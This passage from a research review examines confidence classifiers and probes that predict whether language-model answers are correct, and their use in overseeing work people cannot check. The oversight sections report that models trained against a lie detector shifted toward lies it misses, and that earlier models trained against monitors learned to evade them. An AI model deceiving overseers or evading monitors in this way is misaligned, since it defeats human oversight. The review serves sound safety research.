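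The largest gains came on artificial tasks with a known solution. In one, the model completes a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the right answer is the name that appears only once. When the names came from another language, counterfactual simulation reached 0.997, versus 0.607 for a probe on the last token of the prompt and 0.767 for output confidence.

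The value probe did much worse. Its AUROC averaged 0.75 over the ten changes, compared with 0.71 for the last-token probe and 0.72 for output confidence. An ordinary correctness probe placed where the search had found the controlling features averaged 0.78, so in these tests the probe's location helped more than the new scoring method.

The method also depends on the researchers having some idea of how the model solves the task. They had little idea of this for the exam questions, which share only a multiple-choice format, and on the unchanged version of that task, output confidence (0.81) scored slightly higher than counterfactual simulation (0.79). All ten changes, such as a new currency symbol, left the task itself the same, and scoring answers on a new subject would involve a larger shift.

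The code study is therefore a harder test. Campos and colleagues learned six directions per layer and tried to predict whether the model's verdicts were right:

| Model | Change | Ordinary probe | Value probe | Counterfactual simulation | Output confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | programming language | 0.668 | 0.728 | 0.728 | 0.643 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench | 0.480 | 0.485 | 0.453 | 0.552 |
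| Qwen3-Coder-30B | BigCodeBench to LiveCodeBench | 0.516 | 0.695 | 0.680 | 0.669 |
| gpt-oss-20b | programming language | 0.668 | 0.646 | 0.691 | 0.536 |
| gpt-oss-20b | LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench | 0.478 | 0.599 | 0.572 | 0.598 |
| gpt-oss-20b | BigCodeBench to LiveCodeBench | 0.476 | 0.605 | 0.556 | 0.544 |

For Qwen, the value probe beat the best non-causal method for each language pair by an average of 0.042 ± 0.021, and it was ahead in all three splits of the problems. For gpt-oss, no causal method was significantly better when the language changed. In transfer between benchmarks, the causal scores often beat the ordinary probe but did not consistently beat output confidence.

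The value probe's gain on Qwen is useful mainly for finding problems on which the model judges badly, since all the trained methods had an AUROC of about 0.62 among programs for the same problem. When the methods predicted whether the program was correct, rather than whether the model's verdict was correct, the causal methods had no advantage over the best alternative for either model.

A control experiment suggests that the search finds useful directions in Qwen. Value probes on six random directions had AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.61 after a change of language, compared with 0.70 to 0.75 for the learned directions, so the small number of directions can't explain the gain. In gpt-oss, however, some directions controlled the answer in more than 90% of held-out swaps and still predicted correctness no better than random ones. A successful swap shows that the directions encode the verdict, but they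 can encode a wrong verdict as well as a right one. Each search also takes several hours of GPU time per layer, and testing the resulting score on marked answers is the only way to know whether it helped.

### Falling back on output confidence

If probes work best on familiar questions and output confidence works better on unfamiliar ones, one remedy is to switch between them based on how familiar each question is. Stacey and colleagues propose a simple version called Hybrid Back-Off.

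The method measures how far the hidden state of a new example lies from the training data. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a step as longer in directions where the training data vary little. It then ranks this distance among those of the N training examples and divides the rank by N + 1 to get a number R between 0 and 1. The weight on output confidence is

R + 0.5 if R is at most 0.5, and 1 otherwise

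and the probe gets the rest. With 1,800 training examples, a question whose distance ranks 450th has R = 0.25, so output confidence gets a weight of 0.75 and the probe 0.25. Any question farther out than the typical training example gets output confidence alone. Before combining the two scores, the method converts each to a rank within the test set, because their raw values are on different scales.

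| Answers | Training data | Probe | Output confidence | Hybrid Back-Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, Llama | same dataset | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Short, Llama | nine other datasets | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Short, Gemma | same dataset | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Short, Gemma | nine other datasets | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Long, Llama | same dataset | 0.32 | −0.01 | 0.20 |
| Long, Llama | nine other datasets | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
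| Long, Gemma | same dataset | 0.32 | −0.10 | 0.03 |
| Long, Gemma | nine other datasets | 0.01 | −0.10 | −0.05 |

On familiar short answers, combining the probe with output confidence works better than using either alone. After training on nine other datasets, the combination's PRR is 0.04 above that of output confidence for Llama and 0.03 below it for Gemma. In the three more distant settings, the combination and output confidence have the same PRR for both models (0.57 and 0.64), so combining them protects the user from a bad probe but gains nothing from the training labels.

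On long answers, the method falls back on output confidence even for familiar data, although output confidence doesn't work there. If the distances of familiar questions are spread like those of the training set, half of the questions have R above 0.5, and the probe contributes nothing to their scores. For the other half, output confidence has an average weight of 0.75. Output confidence therefore has 87.5% of the total weight before any shift, which explains why most of Gemma's probe signal disappears. A less drastic weighting would keep more of that signal, but neither the probe nor output confidence is much use on new long answers.

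The distance measures only unfamiliarity, not whether the probe or output confidence is more reliable for a given kind of answer, so whoever chooses the fallback has to know that already. Stacey and colleagues chose output confidence because it had done well on short answers, and they used one of the three short-answer sets to design the method. The method also relies on ranking within the test set, so it can't score answers one at a time as they arrive, although a stored set of earlier scores could replace the test set.

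### Correcting for a new base rate

Unlike Hybrid Back-Off, which changes the order of the answers, recalibration corrects only their probabilities. This matters to anyone who accepts answers above a fixed level of confidence. The simplest correction is the odds formula from the first section, which lowers a score of 0.8 to 0.5 when the base rate falls from 0.5 to 0.2.

Base rates can easily shift this much in real use. Campos and colleagues trained their probes on equal numbers of passing and failing programs, but the share of programs that passed ranged from 24% for Qwen in C++ to 80% for gpt-oss on the full LiveCodeBench set. If nothing else changed, a probe score of 0.8 would mean a 0.56 probability of passing in the first case and 0.94 in the second.

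The "if" is important. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an answer with score s is correct are

[π / (1 − π)] × [P(s | correct) / P(s | wrong)]

where π is the base rate. The correction replaces the first factor and assumes that the second stays the same, in other words that correct answers still get the same spread of scores as before, and so do wrong ones. In the example above, a score of 0.8 is four times as common among correct answers as among wrong ones. If it is only twice as common on the new task, the true probability at a base rate of 0.2 is 0.33, and the corrected score of 0.5 is still too high.

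AUROC gives a partial check of this assumption, because a change in the base rate alone can't lower it. When the AUROC of Qwen's probe for program correctness fell from 0.878 to 0.790 after a change of programming language, the score distributions must have changed too. Correcting for the base rate might still have improved the probabilities, but it couldn't have made them right. A stable AUROC doesn't prove the correction is safe, because all the scores could move up or down together without changing it.

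On a novel task, the new base rate is also unknown. Marking a random sample of answers gives a direct estimate. If 20 of 100 are correct, the 95% interval for the base rate runs from about 12% to 28%, and the corrected value of a 0.8 score can be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.61. If nobody can mark the answers, one can try to infer the base rate from the scores. Suppose 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones scored above some threshold in training, and 32% of all answers score above it on the new task. The base rate would then be (0.32 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20), or 20%. But this calculation, like the correction itself, assumes that the scores of correct and wrong answers are each distributed as they were in training. If 32% of wrong answers on the new task score above the threshold, the base rate could be zero.

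### Training the model to state its confidence

All of these methods leave the language model unchanged. *Confidence Before Answering* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CoCA, which instead trains the model to write a confidence between 0 and 1 before it answers.

During training, the model makes several attempts at each question, and each attempt begins with a stated confidence s. A program marks the answers, and the share that are right, p̂, becomes the target confidence for all the attempts. The reward for the confidence is −(s − p̂)². If six of eight answers are right, p̂ is 0.75, so a stated confidence of 0.9 gets about −0.02 and one of 0.5 gets about −0.06. Because the target comes from the model's current attempts, it stays up to date as the model improves, unlike the targets for a probe trained on old marks.

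Li and colleagues reward correct answers and confidence separately, and each reward trains only the part of the output it scores. They also tried training for accuracy first and then for confidence alone. In the second stage, the model learned to refuse to answer and state a confidence near zero, so its answers were useless even though its confidence was nearly perfect.

For comparison, they trained a small neural network to predict success from the hidden states of a model trained only for accuracy. The table shows AUROC and expected calibration error (ECE) outside the training domain:

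| Model | Trained on | Tested on | AUROC, probe | AUROC, CoCA | ECE, probe | ECE, CoCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | maths | code | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | maths | factual questions | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | maths | code | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | maths | factual questions | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | maths | code | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.16 |
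| Qwen2.5-7B | maths | factual questions | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Llama3-8B | maths | code | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Llama3-8B | maths | factual questions | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | code | maths | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | code | factual questions | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.15 |

CoCA has the higher AUROC in all ten comparisons, by 0.05 to 0.25, and the lower calibration error in nine. None of the changes to probes has shown as consistent an advantage. The result is less clear in distribution. On mathematics, the 7-billion-parameter model's average AUROC was 0.71 with CoCA and 0.84 with the probe. But half of that average comes from two AIME sets of 30 problems each, and the CoCA model solved only one problem in one of those sets.

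However, the two columns cover different answers because CoCA changes the model. The smallest model solved 47% of the code problems after CoCA and 57% after training for accuracy alone, so its confidence score had to separate a different set of correct and incorrect answers. The two versions of the largest Qwen model were equally accurate on code, but the CoCA version was about two percentage points less accurate on mathematics and factual questions. CoCA also requires training questions that a program can mark, and Li and colleagues did not test it on open-ended work such as summaries or dialogue.

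The comparison also leaves out the probability that the model gives to its finished answer, a baseline that has beaten many probes on new tasks. The closest substitute is majority voting, which needs no labels. It samples several answers and uses the share that agree as the confidence. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, with a shorter training run on mathematics, CoCA had a higher AUROC than voting on code (0.74 versus 0.69) but a lower one on factual questions (0.70 versus 0.75). On these tests, voting used 1,600 to 2,000 tokens per question to produce its score, and CoCA used about ten.

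## Using confidence scores to oversee tasks people cannot check

AI systems already produce work that people struggle to check. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) describes scalable oversight as methods that could in theory let people evaluate AI output even when checking it directly has become too difficult or too costly.

Most of these methods give a judge an argument to read. In critique, a model lists possible flaws in a solution. In debate, two models argue with each other in front of the judge. In a prover-verifier game, a strong model must write solutions that a weaker but trusted model can check. A confidence classifier takes very little compute, but it gives the judge only a number and no way to inspect the reasons behind it. Recchia and colleagues argue that a correct verdict isn't enough even in debate or critique, because a judge who rejects a flawed solution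 without finding the actual flaw may not do as well on other problems. This concern applies more strongly to a confidence score, which never points to a flaw.

### The argument and its premises

The case for using a confidence classifier on such tasks rests on five premises:

1. People can label answers to easy tasks reliably.
2. A classifier trained on those labels still ranks correct answers above wrong ones on tasks that people can't label.
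3. It detects whether an answer is true, and not whether people would approve of it.
4. Its threshold keeps its meaning, so that a passed answer is as trustworthy on the new task as on the old one.
5. It keeps working when developers train the model to get high scores.

Not every use of the score needs all five:

| Premise | Ordering a checking queue | Accepting answers unchecked | Supplying a training reward |
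|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable labels | needed | needed | needed |
| Ranking carries over | needed | needed | needed, among answers to the same question |
| Truth, not approval | helpful | needed | needed |
| Stable threshold | not needed | needed | needed if the reward has a cut-off |
| Survives training | not needed | needed if the model trained on the score | needed |

Choosing which answers to check is the use of confidence scores that requires the least reliability from the classifier. Suppose an overseer has 200 answers, 40 of them wrong, and time to check 50. Checking at random finds 10 errors on average. A classifier that passes 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones would flag 32 correct answers and 32 wrong ones, so checking 50 of the flagged answers would find about 25 errors. If the classifier's scores were random, the overseer would find about 10, the same as with no classifier.

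This tolerance disappears if the overseer then relies on the 150 unchecked answers, because that means accepting them based on their scores. A queue also doesn't help with work that nobody can check, however much effort they put in.

The premise about labels doesn't hold automatically, even though it looks like the safest. When Recchia and colleagues built their question sets, their experts approved a question only if it and its answer options were unambiguous. They approved 382 of 396 samples from a set of difficult science questions, but only 222 of 319 from a set of medical questions chosen to be hard for models. If a team leaves ambiguous questions out of its training data, the classifier will score them for the first time in real use.

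### An early test with reward models

Most of the experiments described so far tested whether a classifier's ranking carries over, and the easy-to-hard results were mixed. In an earlier study, *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) set out to test the oversight argument directly. They studied reward models, which score responses so that developers can train a language model to produce better ones. Their reward models predicted which of two responses followed an instruction better, so guessing would be right half the time. The responses came from existing datasets or from ChatGPT, whereas a confidence classifier usually scores the model's own answers.

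Nobody can directly measure how well a reward model performs on responses that people can't judge. Clymer and colleagues therefore built 69 changes of task that loosely resemble this situation but have known answers. They mainly tested LLaMA-30B, which they fine-tuned with low-rank adapters.

Some results looked very good. After training on Python programming instructions, the reward model was right on 84% of questions about US history. After training on easy visual puzzles, it was right on 75% of much harder ones.

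Other tests examined what reward models trained on ordinary instructions had learned. Some prompts offered the responder $100 for disobeying an instruction, and the models often preferred the disobedient response. When an instruction asked for a wrong answer, they tended to prefer an accurate one. They also favoured responses that repeated common human misconceptions.

The researchers compared the trained reward model with a simple rule that needs no training: pick the response that the original language model predicts better. Across the new tasks, the reward model agreed with this rule on 70% of examples and with the correct label on 66%. It therefore predicted which response resembles ordinary internet text slightly better than it predicted which response follows the instruction. On many tasks the same response does both, since there are many ways to get a history question wrong and few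 ways to get it right. That would explain much of the transfer that seemed impressive.

The explanation is incomplete, though. If the reward model had picked up this rule as a shortcut in training, the overlap in mistakes should be largest where the rule worked best on the training data, but the correlation between the two was only 0.2. Clymer and colleagues suggest instead that features common in pretraining text are more prominent to the model, but they call their evidence for this weak.

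They collected the 15 hardest changes into a benchmark and tested seven methods on it. The best method used the difference between the average hidden states for good and bad responses. It scored 12% and ordinary fine-tuning scored 4%, on a scale where the untrained rule gets 0% and training on the target task gets about 48%. On six of the 15 changes, even the best method was near or below chance. On familiar data, however, fine-tuning was right 94% of the time and the best method 86%, so choosing a method by its accuracy on familiar data would again have meant choosing the one that generalised worse.

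The benchmark contains only changes on which ordinary fine-tuning did badly, so it can't show how common such failures are. The models are also old, but there is no strong reason to expect that scale alone has fixed the problem, because larger reward models in the study did better on the broad changes of task but not on those designed to expose a wrong lesson. The researchers acknowledge that a model could do well on every task in the study by imitating human judgement, so the premise about truth remains largely untested beyond human ability.

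### What a passed answer is worth

An overseer who accepts answers unchecked needs to know how many of the accepted answers are wrong, and good ranking doesn't settle this. Take the classifier that passes 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, and apply it to 1,000 answers:

| Answers that are correct | Correct answers passed | Wrong answers passed | Passed answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
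| 80% | 640 of 800 | 40 of 200 | 94% |
| 50% | 400 of 500 | 100 of 500 | 80% |
| 20% | 160 of 200 | 160 of 800 | 50% |

If π is the base rate, T the share of correct answers that pass and F the share of wrong answers that pass, the last column is

πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate, so it can be the same in every row. If the classifier outputs only pass or fail, its AUROC is 0.80 in all of them. But an overseer who has learned to expect six errors per hundred accepted answers will get fifty when the model moves to tasks where it succeeds only 20% of the time.

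To bring the bottom row back to 94% while still passing 80% of correct answers, the classifier would have to pass only 1.25% of wrong answers instead of 20%. A stricter threshold would reduce F, but usually T as well, and the overseer would need labels from the new task to know by how much. Recalibrating the scores would also require such labels, to estimate π.

### Training on the score

The most demanding use of a classifier's score is as a reward. Training tries many kinds of answer and reinforces those that score well, so a rare type of error that the classifier misses can become common. Clymer and colleagues point out that a reward model used for training has to work in the worst case, not just on average. The reward also has to compare several attempts at the same question, and trained scores for code were weakest at this after a change of benchmark or language.

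Retrying has a similar effect. Suppose a model keeps attempting a problem it cannot solve until one of its answers passes. If each wrong answer independently has a 20% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten passes is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

Evidence on training comes from work on lie detectors. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, tested a method called SOLiD on models of up to 405 billion parameters. Like a confidence classifier, the lie detector is a linear probe on a middle-layer hidden state, but it learns from answers labelled truthful or deceptive.

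Detecting lies differs from detecting errors, since even a perfect lie detector would miss honest mistakes. In the study's main dataset, the prompt contains the relevant facts, and a deceptive answer misstates them. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether a probe can detect errors on hard tasks, but it does show what can happen to a probe's threshold on new data and to its usefulness once training depends on it.

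SOLiD is used when labellers choose the better of two responses. Its detector flags suspicious responses and sends them to an expensive labeller who usually recognises lies. The rest go to a cheap labeller who is easily fooled. In the experiments, which simulated both labellers, the expensive one preferred a lie to the truthful response about 12% of the time, and the cheap one did so about 73% of the time. A reward model is trained on these choices, and the language model is then trained to get high rewards from it.

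With a detector that catches 60% of lies, the lie would win 0.6 × 0.12 + 0.4 × 0.73, or about 36%, of these comparisons. But a model that learns to tell only the kinds of lie the detector misses would win 73% of the time, so training can reward those lies even though honesty wins more often on average.

Hollinsworth and colleagues set the detector to catch up to 99% of the lies in the training data. At the 99% setting, undetected lies made up 34% of answers from the smallest Llama model after training and 14% from the largest. If the trained models had told the same kinds of lie as those in the data, the detector would have missed only one lie in a hundred, and undetected lies would have made up at most 1% of answers. Training therefore seems to have shifted the models towards lies that the detector misses, although some of the gap may arise because the detector was set on pre-written answers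 and then applied to the models' own.

The improvement with size is encouraging and was not guaranteed. Larger models are easier to probe, but they might also have been better at exploiting the detector's weaknesses. The researchers also took precautions that a naive developer might not, using the detector only for labelling, never as a direct reward, and limiting how far training could move the model from its starting point. They cite earlier experiments in which models trained directly against a monitor learned to evade it.

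The detector coped badly with new data. The researchers trained detectors on two other datasets, MASK and a small set of simple true and false statements, and compared them with one trained on data like the test set. They set each to catch 90% of lies. The second column below gives the share of honest answers that each flagged, and the other two show what this would mean for 10,000 answers if 100 of them were lies:

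| Detector | Honest answers flagged | Number of false alarms | Flagged answers that are lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, matching data | 0.3% | 30 | 75% |
| Llama 70B, trained on MASK | 3.7% | 366 | 20% |
| Llama 70B, trained on simple statements | 14% | 1,386 | 6% |
| Qwen 32B, matching data | 1.9% | 188 | 32% |
| Qwen 32B, other data (worst case) | 67% | 6,633 | 1% |

In the worst case, the expensive labeller would have to read two thirds of the answers, and SOLiD would save very little. A cheaper variant rejects flagged answers outright. It worked about as well as the full method when false alarms were rare, but here it would penalise many honest answers. A detector trained on pre-written text also did badly on the model's own answers. At the stricter settings, it flagged more than half of an 8-billion-parameter model's truthful answers.

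These comparisons make the transferred detectors look better than they would in practice, because setting a detector to catch 90% of lies in new data requires knowing which of the new answers are lies. Without that knowledge, the threshold might let most lies through instead of raising false alarms. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025), which introduced the method, also found that when lies are rare, most of the expensive labels go towards finding enough lies to train the detector. A confidence classifier would have the same problem if the model rarely made mistakes.

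The lies in this dataset were also easy to spot in the text, and Hollinsworth and colleagues concede that a monitor that just reads the conversation would outperform the probe. They didn't test reasoning models.

### Failures that nobody notices

Hollinsworth and colleagues could count false alarms because they had labels for the new data. Someone overseeing tasks that people can't check has no such labels, so the classifier can fail without anyone noticing.

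Suppose a classifier passes 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. On a task where 80% of answers are correct, it passes 68% of all answers, and 94% of those are correct. The work then changes to a harder task where only 20% of answers are correct. The classifier can't tell right from wrong on this task and passes 68% of both. The share of accepted answers that are correct falls to 20%, but the overseer sees no change because the overall pass rate is still 68%.

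If the classifier had kept working, the pass rate would have fallen to 32%, and the overseer would probably have noticed the drop. Pass rates are therefore worth watching, and so is the distance of new hidden states from the training data, but neither measures how many accepted answers are wrong.

Canavan and colleagues describe a method for detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. Nobody could test it on real cases, so its weakness might stay hidden until it failed catastrophically. They warn that validation on ordinary benchmarks is too optimistic, as one of their own experiments illustrates. Their label-free methods did well on school mathematics under favourable conditions. The same kinds of method did much worse on sequences of computer commands, some safe and some malicious, even with a balanced training set, partly because they responded to features such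 as length. Results often got worse still when 99% or all of the training examples were safe, which is closer to what a real monitor would have to learn from.

### Partial checks

Researchers can estimate how well a confidence classifier will work on tasks nobody can check by training it on the easiest tasks, then testing it on each harder level that experts can still mark. If AUROC falls from 0.85 to 0.82 and then to 0.78, they can reasonably expect a further fall at the next level. A sudden collapse at any of the tested levels would be a reason not to use the score at all.

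The extrapolation assumes that nothing changes at the level where experts can no longer mark the answers. But at that level, the answers experts approve may start to differ from the true ones, so a ladder tests the ranking premise better than the premise about truth. A stricter test would take the training labels from non-experts and the test labels from experts. The experts could then see whether the classifier copies its labellers' mistakes.

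Tests on a smaller model can also give some idea of where a larger one will fail, at least within a factor of ten in size. In GENIES, accuracy on the 69 changes of task correlated at 0.95 between the 13-billion and 30-billion-parameter models, and at 0.74 between a 3-billion-parameter model and the 30-billion one.

Another option is to give answers confidence scores now and grade them once the correct answers are known. This works for forecasts and for research problems whose solutions are not yet public. First Proof, a challenge from early 2026, consisted of ten research-level mathematics problems that its authors had already solved. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running an internal model on all ten. A team could have recorded a confidence score for each attempt before seeing the official solutions.

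Such tests are small, however. Ten attempts give at most 25 pairs of a right and a wrong answer from which to calculate AUROC. Knowing the official solution isn't always enough to grade an attempt, since a model may offer a different proof, and OpenAI notes that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. Solved problems may also be easier than unsolved ones.

The most direct check is an audit, in which experts mark a random sample of the accepted answers. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n checks is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate when an audit finds no errors. The bound is 4.9% after 60 error-free checks, and lowering it to 1% takes about 300. If the experts find one error in 60 checks, the bound rises to 7.7%.

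An audit of this kind doesn't depend on the classifier's ranking, its threshold or what it has learned. It also needs few checks when the error rate is high. In the example where only half of the accepted answers are correct, five random checks would find at least one error 97% of the time. Small error rates take many more checks to detect, and they matter most where one bad answer could do great harm.

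This bound assumes that the experts catch every error. If they miss half, finding no errors in 60 answers bounds the true error rate at about 10%, not 5%. The sample must also be random, and the result applies only to the kind of work sampled. The overseer has to repeat the audit after a change of task or further training on the score.

### OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced largely by an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that they concern 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems the company had given the model. About 42% of the results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Two months earlier, OpenAI had released a smaller set of results, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with proofs formalised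 in Lean.

The day after the October release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and affected two related papers. The company also revised 14 others. The 17 manuscripts with known problems make up 2.4% of the total, but the overall error rate is unknown because nobody had checked all the rest. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still put the formalised share at about 42%. It quotes the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who expects most of the results to be right or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

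Someone could train a confidence classifier to help decide which of the remaining manuscripts to check first. But the release supplies many positive examples and very few negative ones, because a Lean proof shows that a result is correct, while a result without one isn't necessarily wrong. More negative examples could probably be found among the model's attempts at the problems it failed to solve. Sutherland has called on OpenAI to publish those problems too, though for the sake of open science. The formalised results may also be unrepresentative, for example if OpenAI began with those that were easiest to put into Lean.

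Scoring each manuscript separately would miss how they depend on each other. The proof about Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions (whether an algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions) relies on two other new results from the same release, and Leech and colleagues list both as unconfirmed. If each of the three had a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, the whole proof would have a 73% chance. An overseer should therefore check early any results that others build on, even if their scores are fairly high. An audit of 60 manuscripts that rely on a few common arguments also provides fewer than 60 independent checks, because one error can affect several manuscripts.

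A random audit would need specialists from many fields, and the way the papers are written would make their work harder. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his own area and found seven of them relevant and only one formally verified. His review is useful, but those manuscripts weren't a random sample.

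Lean offers a much stronger guarantee than a confidence score because it checks the proof itself, so its verdict doesn't depend on whether the proof resembles earlier ones. *(auto)formalization, but why* (Lee, 2026) explains that Lean establishes the formal statement, given the axioms and assumptions used. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the claim in the paper. *AI is shaking up the field of mathematics. But what comes next?* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports a mismatch in a proof that OpenAI had released in September. The mathematician Anders Hansen showed Brumfiel an equation in which a four had become a five, which made the version checked in Lean weaker than the written one.

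Comparing statements can take far less work than reading proofs. One of the October papers runs to 199 pages and claims a major result about the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced. Leech and colleagues note that the formal statement of the result is nine lines long. In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the help of the company's model Claude. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, too many for anyone to read. The non-profit that develops Lean ran the code through its checker and declared full confidence in the proof the next day. An overseer of medical advice, research plans or long summaries has no comparable checker, and would have to rely on audits and on scores whose accuracy nobody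 can fully test.
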